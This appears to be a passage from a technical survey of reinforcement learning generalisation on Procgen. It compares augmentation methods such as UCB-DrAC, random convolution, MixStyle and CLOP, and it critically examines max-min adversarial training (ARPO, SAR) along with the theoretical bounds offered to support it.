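The returns in $Q_t$ come from training levels, where policies at (1, 1) and (2, 0) earn the same reward, so the rule doesn't directly reward a change for removing a shortcut. The rule still worked well on Procgen. With each game's PPO score set to 100, UCB-DrAC averaged 140 on test levels, and DrAC averaged 138 when given the change with the best test score in each game. Picking changes uniformly at random gave 103. Two methods that used a second learning algorithm, one to choose the change and the other to learn the change itself, scored 105 and 101. *A Comprehensive Survey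 of Data Augmentation in Visual Reinforcement Learning* (2022) also describes this kind of meta-learning as not yet promising enough.

Raileanu and colleagues also directly tested how much policies rely on backgrounds. They replaced the background of training frames with one from another Procgen game and measured the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric variant of KL divergence, between the policy's action probabilities before and after. It averaged 0.25 for PPO, 0.19 for RAD and 0.16 for UCB-DrAC, so augmentation reduced the dependence on backgrounds by about a third.

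### A random first layer

Random convolution originated in *Network Randomization* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2019), which relies on it entirely. The method puts a convolutional layer with random weights in front of the policy network and redraws those weights at every training iteration. The layer changes colours and fine texture but mostly preserves outlines and positions. The policy gets the clean image one time in ten, because training only on randomised images can be difficult. An added feature-matching loss penalises the squared distance between the network's late-layer features on the clean and randomised images. At test time, the method averages the policy's action probabilities over ten random draws of the layer.

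In their simplest experiment, they trained policies on a single CoinRun level and then changed only the style of the background. PPO's success rate fell from 100% to 34.6%. Colour jitter raised the success rate on new backgrounds to 43.1%, and the random layer with feature matching raised it to 78.1%. Without feature matching it was 76.7%, so most of the gain came from the random layer.

Lee and colleagues found similar evidence in image classification, using a correlation between brightness and class that reversed at test time. They trained a classifier on bright dogs and dark cats, then tested it on dark dogs and bright cats. The ordinary network got 40.3% right, which is worse than guessing. Converting the images to greyscale raised accuracy to 70.9%, and using the random layer instead raised it to 84.4%.

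The method assumes that shape determines the right action and colour does not, which can fail. In Procgen's Heist, each key opens the lock of its own colour. Recolouring the whole frame in the same way keeps each key matched to its lock, but if red and green end up looking alike, the agent can't tell which of those keys opens which lock. In a game where red objects are dangerous and green ones are safe, even a recolouring that keeps the two colours distinct would hide which objects are dangerous.

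Raileanu and colleagues measured an average score of 78 for this method across all of Procgen, against 100 for PPO, using settings tuned for CoinRun. Lost colour information may not fully explain the lower score. Success in BigFish depends mainly on telling smaller fish from larger ones, and recolouring preserves size, yet in Bertoin and Rachelson's comparison the random layer scored 0.6 on that game and PPO scored 4.3.

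### Mixing the statistics of two images

Style can also be altered inside the network. A convolutional layer outputs a stack of feature maps, called channels, each recording how strongly some pattern appears at each position. Work on style transfer, which redraws one picture in the manner of another, found that the mean and standard deviation of each channel capture much of an image's colour and texture. Instance normalisation removes these statistics from each image separately:

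$$\mathrm{IN}(x) = \gamma\,\frac{x - \mu(x)}{\sigma(x)} + \beta$$

Here $\mu(x)$ and $\sigma(x)$ are the mean and standard deviation of one channel over all positions in the image, and $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are learned numbers that set a new scale and offset.

MixStyle, which Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2021) introduced in *Domain Generalization with MixStyle*, replaces the learned numbers with a blend of statistics from the image $x$ and another image $\tilde{x}$ in the same batch:

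$$\gamma = \lambda\,\sigma(x) + (1-\lambda)\,\sigma(\tilde{x}), \qquad \beta = \lambda\,\mu(x) + (1-\lambda)\,\mu(\tilde{x})$$

Suppose a channel has the values 1 and 3, with mean 2 and standard deviation 1, and the same channel in the other image has mean 10 and standard deviation 4. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the new mean is 6 and the new standard deviation is 2.5, so the values become 3.5 and 8.5. The second position still has the stronger response, but the overall level has changed. Zhou and colleagues draw $\lambda$ from a distribution that usually gives values near 0 or 1, so the mixed statistics are usually close to those of one of the two images. They mix statistics in half of the training passes and never at test time.

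MixStyle treats a channel's average over the image as style. This is reasonable for a channel that responds to a shade of blue, but the average of a channel that responds to enemies reflects how many there are, and mixing it would damage content. Zhou and colleagues therefore use MixStyle only in early layers. In their tests on classifying photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, accuracy was 79.5% without MixStyle, 82.8% with it after the first three blocks of the network, and 75.6% with it after all four.

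With 500 training levels in CoinRun, MixStyle improved test performance over a baseline that already used augmentation and a penalty on large weights. Zhou and colleagues report this result only as learning curves.

### Swapping neighbouring features

Bertoin and Rachelson's method, channel-consistent local permutation (CLOP), shuffles the output of the last convolutional layer, where each position summarises a patch of the image. It visits the positions in random order and, with probability $\alpha$, swaps each one with a direct neighbour. All channels move together, so the features describing an object stay together. CLOP affects only the policy's branch of the network, not the value function's, and is inactive at test time.

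The assumption is that a good action usually remains good if objects move slightly. This is reasonable when an approaching enemy calls for a jump, but not when the jump's timing depends on the exact distance to a ledge. In the IMPALA network, the final feature map for a Procgen frame is 8 by 8, so one swap corresponds to a shift of about 8 pixels in a frame 64 pixels wide.

CLOP raised test scores in 13 of the 16 Procgen games, with the largest gain in BigFish, from 4.3 to 19.2. It lowered them by 8% to 11% in CaveFlyer, Ninja and Plunder. Bertoin and Rachelson suspect that training had not finished in those three games, since the generalisation gap still shrank. But CLOP also lowered training scores there by 15% to 23%, which alone could shrink the gap. Swapping positions leaves colours unchanged, so CLOP's gains may come from coping with new layouts as much as from ignoring scenery. Swaps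 between arbitrary positions gave lower test scores than local swaps, though still higher than PPO's.

### How much the scores depend on the baseline

Raileanu et al. and Bertoin and Rachelson both used Procgen's easy mode. The table gives test scores as a percentage of each paper's own PPO score, averaged over the 16 games, with the median game in brackets. The percentages in the right-hand column were calculated from the scores in Bertoin and Rachelson's results.

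| Method | Raileanu and colleagues | Bertoin and Rachelson |
|---|---|---|
| Random first layer | 78 (92) | 71 (87) |
| RAD | 131 (114) | 112 (103) |
| UCB-DrAC | 140 (119) | 111 (101) |
| CLOP | not tested | 140 (114) |

UCB-DrAC's gain over PPO falls from 40% to 11% in the second comparison, with almost no gain in the median game. The PPO baselines are also very different. On StarPilot's training levels, PPO scored 29.8 in Raileanu and colleagues' runs and 44.7 in Bertoin and Rachelson's. An improvement over PPO is therefore hard to interpret unless both scores come from the same experiment.

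The averages also depend on a few games. Without BigFish, CLOP's average falls from 140 to 120. IDAAC separates the policy and value networks and trains its features against a discriminator to ignore irrelevant detail, so it is not strictly a method without an adversary. Its average in the same comparison is higher than CLOP's, at 146, but its median is 109 and most of its gain comes from BigFish and Plunder.

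CLOP had the best score in seven games, more than any other method in the comparison. Raileanu and colleagues cite a larger gain, 76% over PPO, for UCB-DrAC combined with a method that chooses which training levels to replay, but that figure is relative to the weaker kind of baseline. They also found that UCB-DrAC outperformed PPO and RAD on four control tasks with video backgrounds. All these results date from 2020 to 2022, so they show what the max-min methods had to beat then, but not which method leads in 2026.

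### Changing the data instead of the image

Another option is to select training data in which the correlation is weaker. *CUPID* (Agia, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) did this for robots that learn by imitation. In one task, a robot arm had to take a book from a shelf, pulling it horizontally if nothing was on top of it and vertically if there was another book on top. The demonstrations contained equal numbers of the two motions, but each motion appeared more often with one background colour. In tests with the white background, which usually appeared with horizontal pulling, the policy often pulled horizontally even with a book on top, and the top book fell. The policy succeeded 44% of the time.

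CUPID runs the trained policy and records whether each run succeeds. It then uses influence functions, which estimate, without retraining, how a trained model would change if one training example had slightly more weight. With these, it estimates how much each demonstration made each action in a run more likely. For each demonstration, it adds the estimates from successful runs and subtracts those from failed runs. Demonstrations with low totals are candidates for removal. In the book task, these were mainly horizontal pulls in front of a white background.

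A policy trained on the selected data succeeded in 21 of 25 trials (84%), compared with 11 of 25 for the comparison policy, a difference of about three standard errors. Another method, which compares successful and failed runs, appeared to identify the stacked book as the cause of the failures. The book was present in those runs but did not cause the mistake.

CUPID can work without anyone naming the spurious feature, but it needs test runs in which the feature causes failures, and demonstrations that go against the correlation. If every white background in the data had come with a horizontal pull, no selection of demonstrations could have separated the two. Selection also discards useful data. In the two-weight example with one disagreeing level in ten, removing the initial gradient on the background means keeping the disagreeing level and one agreeing level, and dropping the other eight.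 The evidence is also from imitation learning, where the dataset is fixed, whereas a reinforcement learning policy keeps collecting new data as it changes.

### The case for an adversary

The random methods choose their changes without measuring what the policy depends on. Suppose a frame has 100 irrelevant details and the policy gives weight to only one of them, as in the (1, 1) example. A method that flips one detail at random flips that one in 1% of frames, so the average divergence is 0.0033 instead of 0.33, and the consistency penalty has almost no effect. An adversary trained to increase the divergence would learn to flip that detail every time. A random method could also reach it by altering everything at once, but this would be more likely to damage content.

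In *Style-Agnostic Reinforcement Learning*, Lee, Ahn and Park (2022) object that a crop can remove an essential part of the image, and that MixStyle can only blend styles already present in the batch. If every training level has a blue or brown background, mixing their statistics is unlikely to produce a bright red one. The paper's max-min method instead trains a generator to produce new statistics for each frame, favouring those that change the policy's action most.

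## The max-min objective and what it assumes

An adversary makes the search for revealing alterations more efficient, but the designer still has to choose which alterations the adversary may make, and most of the method's assumptions come from that choice.

### The common objective

Write $o'$ for an altered copy of the observation $o$, and $B(o)$ for the set of altered copies the adversary may choose from. The objective is

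$$\min_\theta \; L_{\text{RL}}(\theta) + \beta\, \mathbb{E}_o\Big[\max_{o' \in B(o)} \mathrm{KL}\big[\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid o)\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid o')\big]\Big]$$

where $L_{\text{RL}}$ is the loss of an ordinary algorithm such as PPO and $\beta$ is the weight of the consistency penalty. Training adjusts the policy's parameters $\theta$ to make the whole expression small, while the adversary picks $o'$ to make the divergence large. With rewards in place of losses, the policy maximises and the adversary minimises, hence "max-min".

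Rahman and Xue's Adversarial Robust Policy Optimization (ARPO) has this form, as does SAR, the method in Lee and colleagues' *Style-Agnostic Reinforcement Learning*. Both approximate the inner maximum by training a generator network to produce altered versions with a larger divergence. The divergence can have different weights in the policy's and the generator's objectives, although Rahman and Xue set both to 20. ARPO's generator also has loss terms that keep its images realistic.

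The adversary's objective has no term for reward. If a rock blocks the path and going around it on either side earns the same reward, an alteration that moves the policy from 90% left to 90% right produces a divergence of 1.76 without reducing reward. Rahman and Xue criticise random augmentation for ignoring the reward, but reward influences their own generator only through its effect on the policy.

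### One round of updates

In ARPO, the policy first plays a batch of steps on unaltered observations, and the generator makes an altered copy of each frame. The reinforcement learning loss uses only the original frames. Training then updates the policy to reduce its total loss while holding the generator fixed, and updates the generator to increase the divergence while holding the policy fixed. SAR computes one divergence per mini-batch and uses it for both updates, with the sign reversed for the generator.

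In the two-weight example, the logit is $w_1 s + w_2 b$ for exit $s$ and background $b$. One round starts at weights (1, 1), and the adversary can change only the background. Flipping the background lowers the probability of the right action from 0.88 to 0.50, which gives a divergence of 0.33.

The gradient of the expected reward is 0.105 for each weight, so reward alone would raise both equally. The gradient of the divergence is −0.171 for $w_1$ and 0.591 for $w_2$. With $\beta = 1$ and a step size of 0.5, the new weights are

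$$w_1 = 1 + 0.5\,(0.105 + 0.171) = 1.14, \qquad w_2 = 1 + 0.5\,(0.105 - 0.591) = 0.76$$

The divergence drops to 0.18, while the probability of the right action in training only falls from 0.88 to 0.87.

Here the adversary already flips the background completely, so no further improvement is possible. A generator usually reaches this point gradually. Suppose it has so far only lowered the background value from 1 to 0.5. At weights (1, 1), the divergence is then 0.015. Its gradient with respect to the background value is negative, so lowering that value further raises the divergence, and repeated updates move the value towards −1.

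Over many rounds, the background's weight shrinks but does not reach zero, because the reward keeps pushing it up and the penalty's gradient vanishes as the weight approaches zero. The two effects balance near $w_2 = 1/(4\beta)$, which is about 0.01 for $\beta = 20$. The exit's weight keeps growing. An adversary that changes only the background therefore has the effect the designer wants.

The current policy appears on both sides of the divergence, so an update can also reduce the penalty by making the policy's action probabilities on the original frame more even. DrAC, the augmentation method from the previous section, prevents this by treating the original probabilities as a fixed target. Rahman and Xue's formula does not fix them. In the example, fixing the target would increase the penalty's push on the exit's weight from 0.171 to 0.381.

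### The state-adversarial decision process

An earlier form of the penalty comes from research on attacks. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, added an adversary to the Markov decision process. At each step, the adversary replaces the policy's observation with one from a permitted set, chosen to minimize the policy's return. The policy acts on the replacement, but the environment continues from the true state.

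Zhang and colleagues restrict the adversary because an unlimited one could make the problem trivial. They describe the permitted set $B(s)$ as the neighbours of the true state $s$, such as the readings a sensor might give within its margin of error. They then prove a limit on the damage:

$$\max_s \big[V(s) - \tilde{V}(s)\big] \le 2\left[1 + \frac{\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\right] R_{\max}\, \max_s \max_{\hat{s} \in B(s)} D_{\text{TV}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid s),\, \pi(\cdot \mid \hat{s})\big)$$

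Here $V$ is the expected return without an adversary, $\tilde{V}$ is the expected return against the strongest adversary, and $R_{\max}$ is the largest reward in absolute value. The total variation distance $D_{\text{TV}}$ is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities. With two actions, it equals the difference in the probability of either one, so if an action's probability is 0.88 under one policy and 0.50 under the other, the distance is 0.38. The distance is never more than $\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}/2}$, which is 0.40 here. Keeping the KL divergence small therefore limits how much return an adversary can take away.

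The bound is very loose. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and rewards between −1 and 1, the factor in front of $D_{\text{TV}}$ is about 19,800, while two returns can differ by at most 200. The bound is therefore informative only if the policy's action probabilities change by less than about 0.01 in every state. The penalty used in practice also sums over the states in the sampled data, whereas the bound depends on the worst state. For both reasons, the theorem supports using the penalty but does not guarantee the resulting policy's return.

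Zhang and colleagues' experiments give some support for using a penalty instead of training directly on attacked observations. On Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, and without an attack at test time, ordinary PPO scored 3,168, PPO trained with an attack on half of its steps scored only 174, and PPO with the penalty scored 3,704. Under the strongest of five attacks, ordinary PPO's score fell to 734 and the penalised policy's to 1,224.

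Their results also show that the alteration with the largest divergence can do much less harm than another. On Walker2d, a two-legged robot, an attack that maximised the divergence barely reduced PPO's score, from 4,620 to 4,469. An attack that used estimated action values to look for bad actions reduced it to 914. On a third robot, Humanoid, the two attacks were about equally damaging, with scores of 1,140 and 1,036. Max-min training uses the divergence, so it can miss some of the most harmful mistakes.

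Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that researchers in supervised learning had already used penalties of a similar form against overfitting and attacks. Their contribution was to connect the penalty to return in a sequential task.

### Small changes and changes of style

Zhang and colleagues let their adversary change each number in the observation by at most $\epsilon$, known as an $\ell_\infty$ limit. For PPO on the simulated robots, $\epsilon$ was 0.05 or 0.075 on a normalised scale. For Atari images it was 1/255, a single brightness step per pixel. Changes this small lowered a standard agent's score in Pong from 21, the best possible, to −21, the worst. An agent trained with a version of the penalty still scored 21.

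This kind of limit is still standard in research on attacks. *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* (2025) adopts it because most related work does. Some attacks go beyond the usual size limits, such as the one in *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which uses an image-generating model to change the meaning of an observation.

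A size limit describes style poorly. Repainting a blue background brown may change most pixels by 100 brightness steps or more, so a limit of one step per pixel rules it out. Limiting the total change over the whole image doesn't help much. Erasing an enemy's shot that covers four pixels of a 64 by 64 frame changes the image much less than repainting the background, but it can change which action is right.

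The two-weight example shows that a size limit may also fail to distinguish the policies. If the adversary can shift each input by up to $\epsilon$, it can change the logit by at most $\epsilon(|w_1| + |w_2|)$, which is $2\epsilon$ for weights (2, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 2). With $\epsilon = 0.05$, the logit falls from 2 to 1.9 and the divergence is about 0.0005 for all three, so the penalty does not favor the policy that follows the exit.

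The max-min objective can even favour the wrong policy if the background is a stronger signal. Suppose the background input is $3b$ instead of $b$. A policy that follows only the background needs a weight of 2/3 to reach a logit of 2, so a shift of $\epsilon$ in its input changes the logit by $0.67\epsilon$. A policy that follows only the exit still needs a weight of 2, so the same shift in its input changes the logit by $2\epsilon$. Small input changes have less effect on the policy that uses the large, high-contrast feature, which could well be the background.

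In max-min methods for generalisation, the adversary's changes to an observation must preserve its meaning but need not be small. In Song and colleagues' notation, an observation combines features $f(s)$ that mean the same thing in every level with features $g_\theta(s)$ that are specific to one level. The ideal adversary could replace $g_\theta(s)$ with anything another level might contain, however different it looks, but could not change $f(s)$. If no such replacement changed the policy's action, the policy would depend only on $f(s)$.

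No one can write this set down for a real game, and the training data do not supply it. *A Dual-Agent Adversarial Framework for Robust Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Xie and Zhang, 2025) acknowledges this problem in its own method, which would ideally compare the policy's actions on two observations that have the same meaning but come from different levels. Given a frame from one level, the method cannot produce the matching frame from another. ARPO and SAR replace the ideal limit with the structure and losses of their generators, so what counts as style depends on what the generator can change.

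### What the limit does to the two-weight policy

The table shows the effect of changing only the limit, with each row giving the adversary a different choice of inputs to flip. It lists the divergence for three policies that all choose the right action with probability 0.88 in training.

| The adversary may flip | (2, 0), exit only | (1, 1), both | (0, 2), background only |
|---|---|---|---|
| The background | 0 | 0.33 | 1.52 |
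| The exit | 1.52 | 0.33 | 0 |
| Either one, but not both | 1.52 | 0.33 | 1.52 |
| Either one or both | 1.52 | 1.52 | 1.52 |

As with DrAC's penalty, flipping only the background or only the exit favours the policy that follows whichever one was not flipped. Both policies earn the same training reward, so the reward cannot correct the mistake of flipping the wrong one.

Giving the adversary more freedom does not solve the problem. If it can flip either input, but only one at a time, (1, 1) becomes the best of the three, because relying on two features protects the policy against losing one. If it can also flip both inputs together, every policy in the table receives the same penalty, which only makes the policy less certain of its action.

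The game between policy and adversary finds features that influence the policy's action, but it does not determine which of them are spurious. The designer has to supply that information by limiting the adversary, either by listing the permitted changes or by choosing a generator that can change only some things.

The right limit also depends on the reward. Xie and Zhang describe a maze with a red zone. In one version, the agent loses a point for entering the zone, so the zone's position matters. In the other, there is no penalty, and the agent can ignore the zone. The images are identical in both versions, but an adversary that erases the red zone would damage the policy only in the first. Xie and Zhang conclude that a method must learn what is irrelevant as part of reinforcement learning. This makes sense when the features differ in how well they predict reward, but in the two-weight example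 the exit and the background predict it equally well throughout training.

### Ways for the divergence to reach zero

In a short discussion of convergence, Rahman and Xue argue that the divergence becomes zero once the policy is optimal and the generator changes only irrelevant parts of the observation, because the policy then depends only on the true state. They add that training usually stops before the adversarial game reaches this point.

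The argument assumes that the generator changes only irrelevant parts, and this is the most important thing for a user of the method to know. A good policy and a well-behaved generator together imply zero divergence, but zero divergence does not imply either.

A policy that ignores its input always has zero divergence. In the two-weight example, the policy with weights (0, 0) goes left or right with equal probability however the input is altered. Zhang and colleagues give a similar example with three states and two actions. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the best ordinary policy has a return of 100 from every state, but its return falls to 0 if the adversary can disguise any state as any other. A policy that picks its actions uniformly at random has a return of 50 with or without the adversary. With the adversary present, no policy in this example is best from every starting state, so an adversary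 this powerful can leave the policy with no optimum to converge to.

The reinforcement learning loss normally keeps a policy from ignoring its input, because doing so lowers reward. How well it does this depends on $\beta$ and on the adversary's freedom. In the two-weight example, if the adversary can flip both inputs and $\beta$ is 20, the total logit settles at about 0.0125 and the policy chooses the right action with probability 0.503. The value 20 is not special, since real implementations scale rewards and advantages differently, but the result shows how a large penalty and a broad adversary can suppress learning. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the same trade-off for attacks in general, where attacks that are too strong can make the task practically unsolvable and attacks that are too weak do little to make the policy robust.

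An adversary that changes nothing also produces zero divergence, whatever the policy has learned. Training can get stuck there because the gradient is zero when the altered observation equals the original, where the divergence is at its minimum. In the two-weight example, a generator that starts by returning the background unchanged gets no gradient to raise or lower it, even at (1, 1), where a full flip would have a large effect. Zhang and colleagues met this problem when searching for the worst alteration, and they either add random noise to the search or calculate an upper bound on the penalty instead. A generator needs something similar, such as random starting weights or another loss term that makes it change the image.

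In their remark on convergence, Lee and colleagues give two possible reasons for zero divergence. Either the generator has failed and gives every image in the batch the same style or, more probably in their view, the policy concentrates on what stays the same across styles.

If the generator fails by giving each image back its own style, the divergence is always zero. Giving every image the same style isn't enough to guarantee this. Suppose the generator paints every background brown. At weights (1, 1), the divergence is zero for a frame that was already brown and 0.33 for one that was blue, so the average is 0.16 if the two colours are equally common.

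They also suggest that the game may have failed in some of their experiments. SAR scored poorly on several control tasks without visual distractions, and they suspect that training offered too few styles and that the generator moved in an unhelpful direction. But most of the weakness may have come from SAC, the algorithm SAR builds on. On one walking task, SAC scored 373 without any adversary, while SAR scored 325.

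| What has happened | Divergence | Performance when the background flips |
|---|---|---|
| The policy follows only the exit | 0 | Good |
| The policy ignores its input | 0 | No better than chance |
| The generator changes nothing | 0 | Depends on what the policy has learned |
| The generator alters the exit, and the policy follows the background | 0 | Worse than chance |

A low divergence on the generator's images is therefore weak evidence that the policy has dropped a spurious feature. A better check is to test the policy on alterations the generator did not make, such as the backgrounds that Raileanu and colleagues swapped in from other games.

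### Xie and Zhang's bound on test return

Xie and Zhang offer a more formal argument that ignoring irrelevant features improves performance on new levels. They write an observation in level $m$ as $\phi_m(u)$, where $u$ is the underlying meaning and $\phi_m$ is the way the level presents it. The training return $\eta$ is the average over training levels, and the test return $\zeta$ is the average over the full distribution. $M$ is the probability that a level drawn from the full distribution is one of the training levels. They prove that

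$$\zeta(\pi) \ge \eta(\pi) - \frac{2\,r_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\,(1-M)$$

where $r_{\max}$ is the largest reward in absolute value.

The inequality is correct, but it guarantees almost nothing when the training levels are a small sample. Xie and Zhang train on 500 Procgen levels out of a practically unlimited supply, so $M$ is close to zero, and they use $\gamma = 0.999$. If $r_{\max}$ is 1, the subtracted term is about 2 × 1/0.001 = 2,000. Returns lie between −1,000 and 1,000, so even for a policy with a perfect training return, the bound guarantees only a test return of at least about −1,000, which is true of every policy.

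Changing $\gamma$ or the size of the rewards would not help. The largest possible return is $r_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$, so when $M$ is near zero the subtracted term always equals the full width of the range of possible returns. A larger $M$ would help, but for a training return of 500, the training levels must make up more than a quarter of the distribution before the bound rises above the lowest possible return, and more than three quarters before it guarantees a positive test return.

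The source of the problem is simple. The test return is a weighted average,

$$\zeta = M\eta + (1-M)\,\zeta_{\text{unseen}}$$

where $\zeta_{\text{unseen}}$ is the average return on levels outside the training set. The proof allows $\zeta_{\text{unseen}}$ to be as bad as possible. It makes no use of any resemblance between new levels and training levels, which is the only reason to expect a policy to generalise.

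The subtracted term is also the same for every policy. The policies (2, 0) and (1, 1) earn the same training return, so they get the same guarantee from the bound, although only the first still works after the background flips. Training can improve the bound only by raising the training return, and memorising the training levels raises it as well as any other method.

### Where the invariance terms enter

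Invariance, meaning that the policy acts the same way when only the presentation changes, appears in a separate theorem about training return. It concerns an update from an old policy $\pi$ to a new policy $\tilde{\pi}$:

$$\eta(\tilde{\pi}) \ge L - C\left(\sqrt{D_1} + \sqrt{D_2} + \sqrt{D_3}\right)^2, \qquad C = \frac{4\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,A_{\max}$$

Here $L$ is an estimate of the new policy's return from data the old policy collected, and $A_{\max}$ is the largest advantage in absolute value. All three $D$ terms are averages of squared total variation distances, each taken at its worst point. $D_1$ compares the old and new policies on the same observations. $D_2$ measures how much the old policy's actions vary between training levels when the meaning stays the same, and $D_3$ measures the same variation for the new policy. Xie and Zhang argue that reducing $D_2$ and $D_3$ improves the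 guarantee on training return and, through the earlier inequality, the guarantee on test return.

Their proof undercuts this argument. It starts from a lemma that extends an earlier result for ordinary reinforcement learning and has $D_1$ alone in place of the squared sum. The other two terms enter when the proof replaces the direct comparison between the old and new policies with an indirect one through a second level. By the triangle inequality, the indirect distance can never be smaller than the direct one, so the extra terms can only weaken the guarantee.

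Suppose $\sqrt{D_1}$ is 0.01, and $\sqrt{D_2}$ and $\sqrt{D_3}$ are both 0.1. The lemma multiplies its constant by $0.01^2 = 0.0001$, while the theorem multiplies the same constant by $(0.01 + 0.1 + 0.1)^2 = 0.0441$, which is 441 times as large. If the policy becomes perfectly invariant, $D_2$ and $D_3$ are zero and the theorem gives the same guarantee as the lemma, which doesn't require any invariance.

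The guarantee also applies to an idealised algorithm that can measure all three terms. Xie and Zhang cannot measure the differences between observations with the same meaning, so their practical method replaces this measurement with a game between two agents. Their experimental results may still be good evidence for the method, but the theorems do not explain those results.

### What the theory still explains

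The first bound explains why more training levels help in the limit. If the training set covers the whole distribution, $M$ is 1 and there is no gap. But the bound cannot explain how a policy generalises from 500 levels.

Separating meaning from presentation is more useful. Song and colleagues had already pointed out that if levels differ only in presentation, a policy that ignores presentation has no generalisation gap. This argument does not depend on Xie and Zhang's bounds.

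A version for policies that are nearly invariant follows from Zhang and colleagues' proof, which treats a policy under attack as a second policy in the same environment. The same step works for a policy in two levels that share an underlying process. If its action probabilities in the two levels are never more than $\delta$ apart in total variation distance, its returns in those levels differ by at most

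$$2\left[1 + \frac{\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\right] r_{\max}\,\delta$$

This bound depends on the policy and shrinks as the policy becomes more invariant, as a bound used to justify max-min training should. But it is extremely loose. With $\gamma = 0.999$ and $r_{\max} = 1$, the factor multiplying $\delta$ is about 2 million, so the bound is informative only when $\delta$ is below about 0.001.

The method's central assumption is that if the policy's action probabilities stay close on the generator's images, they will also stay close in a new level. Training can compare them only on those images. If the generator has only swapped blue and brown backgrounds, a low divergence is weak evidence that the probabilities will stay close in a level with a red one.

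Procgen does not fit the assumption that levels differ only in presentation, because a level's seed sets its walls and ledges as well as its artwork. Xie and Zhang define the underlying process by excluding every variable that the level can affect. Taken literally, this would exclude the walls of a maze. One could instead treat the layout as part of the starting state, in line with Bertoin and Rachelson's view that all levels belong to one decision process. The walls then count as content, but different levels start from different underlying states, so a policy that ignores the artwork can still solve one maze and fail in the next.

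## Generators that repaint the image

ARPO's generator redraws a frame to resemble frames from other parts of the training data. Rahman and Xue also published a simpler method, Thinker, which uses the same kind of generator but doesn't train it against the policy.

### Thinker

*Bootstrap State Representation using Style Transfer for Better Generalization* (Rahman and Xue, 2022) presents Thinker, a method named after counterfactual thinking, such as asking what a frame would look like if its blue background were red. A policy with random weights first plays the game to collect frames. A clustering algorithm groups these frames by appearance, and an image-translation network called StarGAN learns to redraw a frame from one group in the style of another. This generator then stays fixed. The policy plays on ordinary frames, the generator redraws every frame in the batch, and PPO trains the policy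 on the redrawn frames.

In one sample from the Procgen game Dodgeball, the generator turns a grey background mostly blue and leaves the small dots and the bars in place. A random crop of the same game cuts away much of the scene.

Training on redrawn frames, like training with RAD, can pair an action with an image that no longer shows the reason for it. The policy chose each action from the original frame, so if the generator paints over a ball that the policy successfully dodged, PPO reinforces dodging in an image with nothing to dodge.

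Redrawing every frame can also reverse a correlation instead of removing it. In the two-weight example, a blue background always goes with an exit on the right. Suppose the method uses two clusters, the minimum, and the generator swaps blue and brown backgrounds without changing the exit. In the redrawn frames, a brown background always goes with an exit on the right. Training from zero weights now leads towards (1, −1) instead of (1, 1), and that policy does no better than chance on the original frames. A third cluster weakens this effect, because each frame can then take either of two new styles. Training on an equal mix of original and redrawn frames would remove the effect.

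A run of 25 million steps took about 14 hours with Thinker, including two hours to train the generator, and about 8 hours with PPO alone. Thinker therefore made the run about 75% longer, though Rahman and Xue call the extra time negligible by the standards of deep reinforcement learning.

### How ARPO forms its clusters

Rahman and Xue first posted ARPO in 2021, although the version usually cited dates from 2023. Unlike Thinker, ARPO computes PPO's loss only on the original frames, so a bad redrawing cannot pair a reward with the wrong image, and it keeps training the generator as the policy's adversary throughout.

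Both methods form their clusters in the same way. A ResNet (an image-classification network already trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs) reduces each frame to 1,000 numbers. In Thinker, these come from the layer just before the final probabilities, so each number is a score for one ImageNet category, such as a breed of dog. Two frames count as similar if they resemble the same kinds of photograph.

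A Gaussian mixture model then sorts the frames into clusters. It treats the vectors as samples from several bell-shaped distributions, estimates the centre and spread of each, and assigns each frame to the one most likely to have produced it. Rahman and Xue use three clusters and fit them once, at the start of training. They define style as whatever the images in a cluster have in common, so the clustering determines what the generator treats as style.

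### StarGAN and the three losses

Choi, Choi and colleagues (2017) designed StarGAN to edit photographs of faces. They trained it on about 200,000 pictures of celebrities, each with 40 yes-or-no labels, and used the labels for hair colour, gender and age. Earlier methods needed a separate generator for every ordered pair of styles, so four styles required 12 generators. StarGAN has one generator, which takes an image and a target label. ARPO uses cluster numbers as the labels.

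Let $x$ be a frame, $c'$ its own cluster and $c$ the target cluster. The generator's output is $x' = G(x, c)$. The discriminator has two outputs, a score $D_{src}(x)$ for how real an image looks and a probability $D_{cls}(c \mid x)$ that it belongs to cluster $c$. The adversarial loss uses the first:

$$L_{adv} = \mathbb{E}\big[D_{src}(x)\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[D_{src}(G(x,c))\big] - \lambda_{gp}\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\big(\lVert\nabla D_{src}(\hat{x})\rVert - 1\big)^2\Big]$$

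The discriminator increases $L_{adv}$ by scoring real frames high and redrawn frames low. The generator decreases it mainly through the second term, by producing images that score high. The last term, which has weight $\lambda_{gp} = 10$, makes training more stable by keeping the slope of the score close to 1 at points $\hat{x}$ on a line between a real and a redrawn image.

The discriminator, generator and policy minimise these losses:

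$$L_D = -L_{adv} + \lambda_{cls}\,\mathbb{E}\big[-\ln D_{cls}(c' \mid x)\big]$$

$$L_G = L_{adv} + \lambda_{cls}\,\mathbb{E}\big[-\ln D_{cls}(c \mid x')\big] + \lambda_{rec}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\lVert x - G(x', c')\rVert_1\big] - \beta_2\,\mathrm{KL}\big[\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot \mid x')\big]$$

$$L_\theta = L_\pi + \beta_1\,\mathrm{KL}\big[\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot \mid x')\big]$$

Here $L_\pi$ is the PPO loss. The classification terms, weighted by $\lambda_{cls}$, train the discriminator to classify real frames by cluster and the generator to produce images that the discriminator assigns to the target cluster.

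With these terms alone, the generator could ignore its input and return any convincing frame from the target cluster. Choi and colleagues therefore added the reconstruction term, or cycle-consistency loss. The generator translates the redrawn frame back to the original frame's cluster, and the loss adds up the absolute differences between the result and the original. If the first translation removed a ball, the second should have no information about where to put it back, so the loss should be high.

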